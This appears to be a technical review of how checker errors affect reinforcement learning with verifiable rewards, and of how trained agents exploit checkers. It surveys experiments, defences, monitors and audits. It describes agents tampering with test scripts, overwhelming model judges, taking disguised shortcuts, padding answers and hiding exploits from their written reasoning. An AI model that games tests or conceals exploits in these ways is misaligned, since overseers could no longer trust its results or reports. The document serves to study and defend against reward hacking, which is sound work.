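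Let p be the policy's true success rate, f the share of failed attempts that the checker accepts, and m the share of successful attempts that it rejects. In these terms, the earlier formula for the chance of acceptance gives the observed success rate, q:

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − m)p

Statisticians call the factor 1 − f − m Youden's index, or J. VerifierBench uses the same measure, but on a scale that ends at 100 instead of 1. If f and m are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, J is positive and a better policy always has a higher q. If they add up to exactly 1, every policy has the same q, and if they add up to more than 1, worse policies have a higher q.

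Suppose f = 0.05 and m = 0.30, so J = 0.65. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has an observed success rate of 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.57, and a perfect policy reaches only 0.70. Both observed rates are too low, but they rank the policies correctly, which is what training needs.

In practice, f often differs between policies, because it is an average over many kinds of failure. A checker that accepts a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle in the bin may have a low f for a policy that rarely knocks bottles over. A policy that does it constantly has a high f with the same checker. The last row of this table shows what can happen:

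| Policy | True success rate | Share of failures accepted | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.02 | 5% | 0.063 |
| Average | 0.50 | 5% | 0.375 |
| Good | 0.80 | 5% | 0.57 |
| Exploits a gap in the checker | 0.10 | 60% | 0.61 |

Training on this checker would favour the policy that exploits the gap. That policy succeeds one time in ten, but it earns more reward than the one that succeeds eight times in ten.

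### When success is rare

In 1,000 attempts by the beginner policy, the checker accepts 14 successes and 49 failures, so only 22% of the rewarded attempts are successes. For the good policy, 98% of the rewarded attempts are successes.

The beginner can still learn from these rewards if the false acceptances are random. Each way of failing then earns a reward 5% of the time, while succeeding earns one 70% of the time, so over many attempts training favours success. But if all 49 false acceptances come from the same kind of failure, the checker consistently rewards that failure, and does so more often than it rewards success.

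The training algorithm can make this worse. When the checker accepts only one attempt in a group, GRPO gives that attempt a large advantage. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* (Budianu and Bejar) points out that another method, MaxRL, weights accepted attempts by (N − K)/K when the checker accepts K of N. If it accepts one attempt in 16, that attempt gets a weight of 15, whether or not it is correct.

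### How much random error training can tolerate

*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, calls an error *random* if it depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, and *systematic* if it depends on some property of the attempt, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing that property, but not random ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, each attempt is either good or bad, and the success rate p grows at the speed

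η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The sign of J determines the direction: the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is 0 and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, the model predicts that the policy eventually becomes as good as it would with a perfect checker. Hence the title: the errors change the rate of learning but not its fate.

Checker errors slow learning much more when the policy rarely succeeds. With f = 0.05 and m = 0.30, the formula gives 67% of the error-free speed for a policy that succeeds half the time, but 37% for one that succeeds 2% of the time. Many training setups also penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles at a point that depends on J, so random errors can also lower the final result.

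To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests as the checker and randomly flipped some of its verdicts on individual attempts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows the average of five runs after two passes through the training problems.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved |
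|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model collapsed when J was slightly negative, as predicted. The two rows with J = 0.3 also fit the formula. At the starting success rate, √(q(1 − q)) is about 0.19 with only false rejections and 0.44 with only false acceptances, so learning should begin more than twice as fast with the false rejections. (The formula predicts the opposite once the policy nearly always succeeds.)

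The experiment stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so it does not confirm that they would eventually catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by giving two small Qwen models more attempts at each school mathematics problem. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more computation.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report a higher tolerance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the benchmark MBPP, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts at once, with a fixed probability. The average score late in training was within one percentage point of the error-free score (0.890) at error rates up to 20%, two points below it at 30%, and substantially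 lower at 40%. The 20% result is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The tolerance depends on what the errors reverse. This table gives the best validation score when the error rate is 10%:

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group of attempts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for a group of attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
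| All results for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing the checker's verdict on every attempt in a group turns every advantage into its negative. If this happens 10% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction at 80% of its strength. Reversing the verdict on a single attempt can instead make a failure look like the best attempt in its group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but in all four cases individual errors lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, and group errors lowered it by no more than 1.4.

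Neither kind of error is much like a generated checker's errors. A checker written in code normally repeats its mistakes, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a program that wrongly passed once would probably fail the next time. They say they did not test persistent errors.

Wrong rewards can harm other models much more. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for a fixed share of mathematics questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

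Results with Qwen models also need care because some of these models improve even with meaningless rewards. According to the same review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct ones raised it by 29.1. Llama models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. It could reconstruct the rest of over half the problems when given the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

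### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A systematic false acceptance can ruin training even if it is rare at first. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, fell to 0.6% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and stopped rising at 64.3% when it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly".

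The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much more reward the trigger earned than an ordinary answer. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little from it. A developer can't see any of this in an overall error rate. If the untrained model writes "python" in one answer out of a thousand, a checker that accepts every answer containing it will look almost perfect when tested on that model's answers.

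Model judges can fail in a similar way. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The researchers did only one training run with each judge and did not establish how the model earned the extra reward.

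Some systematic errors do harm even when the policy can't exploit them in the same way on every question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used answer keys that contained the model's own wrong answers, so the checker rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Each question had a different wrong answer, so no single phrase would earn reward on all of them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

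Much of the apparent disagreement about how much checker error training can tolerate therefore comes from the type of error. Results suggesting that training can withstand error rates of 20% or more come from random reversals. The wrong answer keys and the keyword triggers were systematic errors, and for the triggers, no error rate measured before training would be a safe limit.

### A direct test of leaky unit tests

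In the previous experiments, either researchers added the errors on purpose or a model judge made them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the false acceptances that a widely used set of unit tests already makes. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results.

In the experiment, Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds for each version. In one version, the reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from MBPP+, an automatically generated set with about 105 tests per task. Zhang then scored both versions on 292 new tasks, using the larger kind of test set for each task.

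The model that trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but was only 0.20 points worse on the new tasks. The upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. But both versions gained only about 2 points from training, so a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of the gain.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. In most of the other cases, the larger set had rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs or run out of time. The share of wrong programs had been 68.84% in an early version of the audit and fell as Zhang found more faults in the larger set. Counting every program that failed the larger set as wrong would have given about twice as many wrong programs.

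Training did not make the false acceptances more common, even in a longer run of 800 steps. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same errors. In most groups, correct and incorrect programs that passed the tests earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the incorrect ones. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger set of tests, so training could reinforce only incorrect programs.

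The false acceptances were also easy to predict. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the model before training and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On tasks with at least one such solution, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

MBPP's errors are systematic, since the same tests accept the same wrong program every time. But a program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task is of no use on another, whereas the keyword trigger "python" earned a reward on every problem. Zhang's models were also small and their training was short, so the result is not evidence that a larger model would fail to find a more general trick.

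### What false rejections do

A false rejection stops the policy from learning a valid strategy, although it doesn't reward failure. Suppose a robot can close a drawer 90% of the time with its elbow or 40% of the time by the handle, but the checker accepts only the handle. The average reward is then 0 for using the elbow and 0.4 for using the handle, so training favors the less reliable method.

A false rejection can also discourage a valid method, just as a server failure scored as 0 would. If all eight attempts in a group succeed but the checker rejects one for using an unusual method, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about −2.65.

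Policies sometimes adapt to a checker's mistakes. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, a faulty checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Those answers continued to earn reward, but they would not satisfy someone who wanted English.

*TinyV* (2025) proves that false rejections reduce how much a model learns from each training step. For mathematics, it proposes using a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. The review does not give a false acceptance rate for the small model, and a policy could learn to exploit that model too.

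The average value of m does not show how the false rejections are spread across tasks. The policy can still learn every task if a checker rejects 30% of the successes on each one, but if the checker rejects all the successes on 30% of the tasks, the policy gets no useful signal from those tasks. VerifierBench found mostly the second pattern in generated checkers. A checker that rejects every attempt at a task wastes computation because it gives GRPO nothing to learn from. One that rejects every success and accepts a few failures is worse, because it rewards only failures, which makes J negative for that task.

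Model-written unit tests can easily produce this pattern. If each of 15 tests has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 26% (1 − 0.98^15). With an all-or-nothing reward, that one test could reject every correct program. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) therefore rewards programs according to the share of tests they pass. It also selects tests that catch different kinds of faulty code, to reduce false acceptances. Partial credit limits the harm from one wrong test but again lets a model earn reward without completing the task.

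### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows f and m, there is a simple way to remove the effect of random errors on the average reward. It replaces each verdict r, which is 0 or 1, with

corrected reward = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.05 and m = 0.30, the reward becomes 1.46 for an acceptance and −0.077 for a rejection. A successful attempt then earns 0.7 × 1.46 − 0.3 × 0.077 = 1 on average, and a failed one earns 0.05 × 1.46 − 0.95 × 0.077 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

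*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of method a *backward correction* and applies it after GRPO has computed the advantages. GRPO would cancel a correction made to the rewards beforehand, because it subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. The method becomes unstable when J is small. At J = 0.1, it multiplies every difference in reward by ten, including those due to chance.

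Their other method, *forward correction*, needs only m. During training, a small language model rechecks some of the answers that the main checker rejected and estimates how many were correct. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the researchers added false rejections that depended on an answer's format, the method scored 31.2, versus 20.4 without correction. With the natural errors of real checkers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which needs estimates of both rates, reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

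Neither correction works when a policy changes its own f. In the earlier example, the backward formula correctly turns the good policy's 0.57 into 0.80. But it turns the exploiting policy's 0.61 into 0.86, when that policy's true success rate is 0.10. The formula assumes that the checker accepts 5% of the exploiting policy's failures, but the checker actually accepts 60%. Because the formula rescales all scores in the same way, it can never reverse the order of two policies. The forward correction also failed on the answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

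Another approach, from *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is meant for checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. It treats rejected attempts as known failures and accepted ones as unproven. It gets more information from checkers that catch more failures. In the paper's measurements, public unit tests caught 82–91% of failures, while a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%. The approach would suit a generated checker that is too lenient, but not the overly strict ones in VerifierBench, which reject many valid solutions.

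### Where the checkers in these experiments came from

Few of these results come from checkers that a language model wrote:

| Study | Source of the reward | Did a language model write the checker? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Unit tests supplied with the problems | No | Random, added on purpose |
| Plesner and colleagues | Unit tests from MBPP, or a model judge | No; the judge gives its verdicts directly | Random and added on purpose, or the judge's own |
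| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* | Rules for checking arithmetic | No | Random and systematic, added on purpose |
| Cai and colleagues | Rules for checking mathematics answers | No; a model rechecks some rejections | Added on purpose, and natural |
| Zhang | MBPP's original tests, or the larger automatically generated set | No for the original tests | Natural and systematic |
| *Robust Code RL* | Unit tests | Yes | Natural |

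The formula for q applies to any checker, but the measured tolerances may not carry over to generated ones. A generated checker's mistakes are usually systematic, so it may reject every success on one task and make no mistakes on the next. The training tasks in the experiments were also mostly mathematics and short programs. *Checking the Checkers* found audits of checkers for tool-using agents, but no studies of how those checkers' errors affect training.

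## How trained agents exploit a checker and how to catch it

When training makes false acceptances more common, the agent has found a condition the checker leaves out, a bug in the checking code, or a way to change what the checker reads. The table gives a documented example of each.

| Route | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is incomplete | A script has to copy a disk image. The checker tests that the copy exists and matches the original. The agent gives the original a second name instead of copying it. | Test that the two files are independent |
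| The checking code has a bug | The checker searches a settings file for a required line. It also counts the line inside a comment, which the system ignores. | Read the file the way the system reads it |
| The agent alters the evidence or the checker | The checker runs a system program that lists the available screen resolutions. The agent has replaced that program with one that prints the expected list. | Run the check where the agent can't change anything |

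All three examples come from an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They prompted three advanced models to pass each checker without doing the task or seeing the checker's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), 238 of which came from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. The audit did not measure how often an agent would exploit these checkers during training.

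The third route can target a game's state as well as files. In the games in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model writes a program that takes the live environment as input and chooses an agent's moves. When the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it wrote five programs that changed the environment's state to raise the agent's reward, and all five passed the automatic code checks. Giving the program a read-only copy of the state would prevent such changes.

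### Passing the check without learning the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker with an incomplete condition for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it gets every label right. A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it can't be used to label any other train.

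To detect these shortcuts, the researchers also ran each answer on a copy of the puzzle with every train and car renamed. Answers that list the original names fail on the copy, while real rules still work because they mention only properties such as colour.

GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, including 184 of the hardest 250. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some shortcuts were disguised. In one, GPT-5 wrote a rule that looked general, but its conditions named individual cars.

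Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, because models that apparently lacked this training took no shortcuts. That comparison is weak, since OpenAI does not disclose how it trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models that had this training also took none. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other for its score on the renamed puzzles. In the first copy, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, only the original score kept rising, and it ended about 3.5 points above the renamed score on a 10-point scale. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

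The researchers designed this checker themselves, but a language model could easily write one with the same gap, because applying a rule to the given examples is the obvious test. The renaming method works for other tasks where the agent produces a rule or program that can run again on new data. It can't test a one-off result, such as a mug in a drawer.

### An agent that overwhelmed a model judge

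*Gaia2* is a benchmark of tasks in a simulated phone with email, calendar and other apps. People listed the actions that a successful agent must take in each task, and a program compares the agent's actions with the list. The program requires exact matches for values such as an email's identifier. For free text, it calls a language model to judge whether the agent's message is equivalent to the listed one.

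Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used this checker as a training reward in *Gaia2*. In search tasks, the only action it examines is the final answer. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers then added a check of the answer's style, the same for every task, and the exploit stopped. They give no figures for how often it had worked.

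On 450 human-labeled attempts, 99% of those the full checker accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a model judging alone. But a checker that is accurate on a fixed set of attempts can still fail against an agent that learns to fool it during training.

People designed the Gaia2 checker and wrote its reference actions, and a model supplied some of the verdicts. A generated checker made only of code has no model judge for an agent to overwhelm, but one that calls a model, as AutoPyVerifier's checkers do to extract fields from an answer, could have the same weakness. A simple precaution would be to have code limit the length and format of an answer before passing it to the model.

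### Padding that the checker cannot detect

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the true reward for every attempt. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the level of authorisation. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high when the model names all the features that mattered and few others.

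The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against flawed versions of this checker. One version tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. It doesn't penalize extra features, so a model can pass by naming nearly all of them. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after 150 steps | What happened |
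|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | The explanations improved |
| Tests only whether the named features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | The model named more and more features |
| Tests only whether the relevant features are included | 0.692 | The model named more and more features |
| Tests only whether the decision is right | 0.714 | 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | The explanations got worse |
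| Has one rule of the policy missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | No clear harm |

In the first run with the sufficiency test, the flawed checker gave the final model an average score of 0.940, while the true average was 0.667. The test of the decision alone failed because the model already got nearly every decision right, so almost every attempt earned 1 and the model had nothing left to learn from.

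An audit before training measured each checker's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The error was 0.504 for the test of the decision alone, about the same as a coin toss, and 0.208 for the sufficiency test. For a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the selection error between a success and a failure is the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Checkers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low, at the same selection error and share of useful training steps.

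The sufficiency test lowered the final true score in all ten repeat runs, which used different software and settings. The drop relative to exact rewards ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their audit is therefore better for choosing between checkers than for predicting how much a particular one will lower the score.

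The researchers designed all these flaws, but similar ones could appear in generated checkers. For example, a checker might test that an agent refunded the right order but not that it refunded no others, so an agent that refunded every order would pass.

### A pass rate that hides a decline

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team (2026) trained a coding model on real bugs from GitHub. The people who fixed the bugs had also written the tests, and an AI agent built the scripts that run the tests and return pass or fail. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history, since these could contain the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

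An automated review of the model's attempts found that some suspicious behaviour paid off and some did not:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the scripts that run the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

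Tests of the finished code can't show whether the model worked out a fix or copied it. Someone who only wants the bug fixed may not mind, but rewarding copied fixes trains the model to search for answers instead of debugging.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and penalises suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined new attempts, and the team added any recurring tricks to the monitor's list of suspicious patterns. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

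| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would choose the model trained without the monitor. During that model's training, the pass rate could rise even as the share of passes without flagged behaviour fell sharply. But the model trained with the monitor was also evaluated with it, so any trick the monitor misses would count as a clean pass. The monitor may also flag correct fixes.

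The team saw a similar problem when models built web pages. The model learned to write increasingly long code to raise its score when the judge read the code and looked at screenshots. Training with a judge that operated the page in a browser led to higher test scores and stable code length.

The experiments show that particular rewards lost their value, but they don't establish the team's broader conclusion that no fixed reward stays useful as a policy keeps improving. In Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests, false acceptances did not become more common even after 800 steps, though the model was small. Generated checkers that read only the final state have the same blind spot as the GitHub tests, so developers should at least keep the full record of each attempt and review these records as the policy improves.

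### Effects outside the task

Learning to exploit a checker may change how a model behaves on other tasks. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that models that learned to exploit coding environments also showed harmful behaviour in unrelated evaluations. The researchers told the model about the exploits in the prompt in one version of the experiment, and by first fine-tuning it on synthetic documents about them in another.

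Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They used programming problems whose checkers had three deliberate weaknesses. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When the models had only the synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to exploit the checkers, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

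The wider effects were much less consistent. The highest average rate of misaligned behaviour with synthetic documents alone was 12.8%, for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of this came from one evaluation about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65%. Some misalignment also appeared in a comparison model trained with the exploits disabled, so the effect of learning to exploit the checker is uncertain. In two of the four models, fine-tuning on the documents increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not found.

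People put the weaknesses into these checkers, and the models knew about the exploits before reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply to an agent that discovers a gap in a generated checker by trial and error. A developer who finds that a policy exploited its checker should still test the policy on unrelated tasks, because the effect has appeared in some models.

### Keep the checker and its evidence out of reach

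The first precaution is to run the checker in a separate environment. In Zeng and colleagues' system, after the agent finishes, a script copies only the files on a list of expected outputs into a fresh sandbox that contains the checker. The system creates the first version of this list by running a known solution and recording which files change.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 earned the reward by cheating. "Repaired" means that up to 15 rounds of automated attacks and repairs followed the separation.

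| Tasks | What the attacker knew | Original | Separated | Separated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | The checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| SETA | The task only | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA | Published exploits | 98.7% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
| SETA | The checker's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

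Separation made most published exploits useless, but hardly helped against an attacker that could read the checker's code. That attacker could still look for missing conditions and bugs, and submit output files that exploit them. Developers should therefore hide the code as well. Even then, an agent could still learn by trial and error what the checker accepts. The researchers tested only models prompted to cheat, not models trained on these checkers.

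The developer should also keep the checker unchanged during each stretch of training and record its version with every verdict. Otherwise, a jump in reward could come from a change in the checker instead of the policy. This is good practice, though none of these studies measured its benefit. Any gaps in the checker will remain while it is unchanged, so the developer needs to schedule times to review and repair it.

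### Hold back a second check

A developer can't find wrongly accepted attempts from the training logs alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this by comparing two situations with the same checker and tasks, one where every accepted attempt is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it runs the same way in both situations and produces logs with the same statistical properties. An alarm based on those logs would go off equally often in both. To detect the errors, the developer needs outside information about what is correct, such as a second check that the policy never trains on.

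*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of model judges as a second check on medical and science answers. When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. With a stronger judge, the reward stayed close to the panel's scores, and the policy's benchmark score kept rising, to 0.316.

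A growing gap between the training reward and the held-back score is the warning sign of exploitation, but a constant gap may be harmless. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, a checker with a missing rule scored the trained models more than 0.3 below their true scores, yet they improved about as much as models trained with exact rewards.

Small changes are also hard to distinguish from sampling noise. If the held-back check scores 200 attempts and half succeed, the success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A developer should therefore check that a gap persists over several measurements before stopping a run.

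The second check is useful only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of possible exploits and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the same model wrote both checkers and misread the objective in the same way each time, up to 10% could get past both. None of the studies above measured how often two checkers by the same model miss the same exploits. Having a different model write the second checker, as in the comparison before training, probably helps, but it is safer to also base the second check on different evidence, for example by checking camera images as well as the simulator's state, or by rerunning the agent's program on renamed data.

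A single held-back score can also hide an exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to name too many features and tested it on real access policies. It had the highest overall score of any version, 0.779, because naming nearly every feature happened to score well on those policies. The problem showed only in the share of named features that mattered, which was tied for the lowest.

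### Read rewarded attempts

People should read a random sample of the rewarded attempts. If exploits make up 5% of them, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If exploits make up 1%, the same chance requires a sample of 299. A second sample can focus on unusual cases, such as attempts that use a new strategy or succeed at a task the policy had always failed.

Readers can miss exploits that look like honest work, such as GPT-5's disguised lists. The model's written reasoning may not reveal them either. Golechha and colleagues found that some models reasoned about solving the problem properly and then used an exploit without mentioning it. Readers should therefore compare what the agent did with the objective, as viewers could when the simulated humanoid threw the package.

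Audit results can also be used to correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a method called *projected audit correction*, which starts with the attempts that an audit found were wrongly accepted and calculates the change to the model that would make them less likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect how fast total acceptance grows, then adds the rest to the normal training step.

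The researchers tested the method on the digit-replacement task where ordinary training had cut correctness to 2.2%. The checker for this task looked only at the last two digits. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the audit covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it covered a random quarter of them. But the task was simple, the model had only half a billion parameters, and the audit's labels were always right.

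Human audits on that scale would still be expensive. If the checker accepted 40% of attempts, auditing a quarter of those would cost a tenth as much as having people judge every attempt, or about $2,500 for a run like Agent World Model's. The verdicts would probably also be less reliable.

### Repair the checker, then deal with the policy

Once someone has found an exploit, the developer should pause training and repair the checker. Zeng and colleagues automated this with one model that attacks the checker and another that repairs it. The attacker can read the checker's code, which helps a weaker model find gaps before a stronger one does. The system accepts a repair only if it passes three tests:

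- a review finds that the repair has not weakened the checker or changed the task;
- known correct solutions still pass;
- a model that has not seen the checker or any solution can still solve the task.

These tests prevent repairs from making the checker too strict. Claude Opus 5 honestly solved 93.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks before the repairs, 91.2% after repairs made with these tests, and 71.2% after repairs made without them. In one task, the repaired checker accepted all 11 known solutions, but the repair had left a file off the list of outputs to copy. The mistake was exposed when a new correct solution that needed the file failed.

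Repeated rounds worked better than a single repair. An attacker that could read the code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after repeated rounds, compared with 83.3% when the system first collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made one repair under the same three tests. Each repair can leave or create other gaps, so the developer should also fuzz the new version, as Ray advises.

The developer can run the repaired checker on saved attempts to see when the exploit first appeared. The cautious choice is to return to a policy saved before then and resume training with the repaired checker. Continuing from the current policy may also work. In the digit exercise, about 30% of the examples used for training before reinforcement learning were answers that exploited the checker, and the correction still made such answers rare. But that experiment involved one known exploit, and a policy that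 has learned several may keep some that the repaired checker still accepts.

Attempts that used the exploit should not go into later training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could learn to exploit tests when only 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained such exploits, and that later reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common. Rechecking all the attempts with the repaired checker is therefore better than deleting only the examples people noticed.

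The developer should also test the policy on exploits it has not encountered. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own vulnerable checker, and one secure checker for comparison. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used the others more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. After the developer repairs one checker, the policy may therefore still be more likely to exploit the next one.
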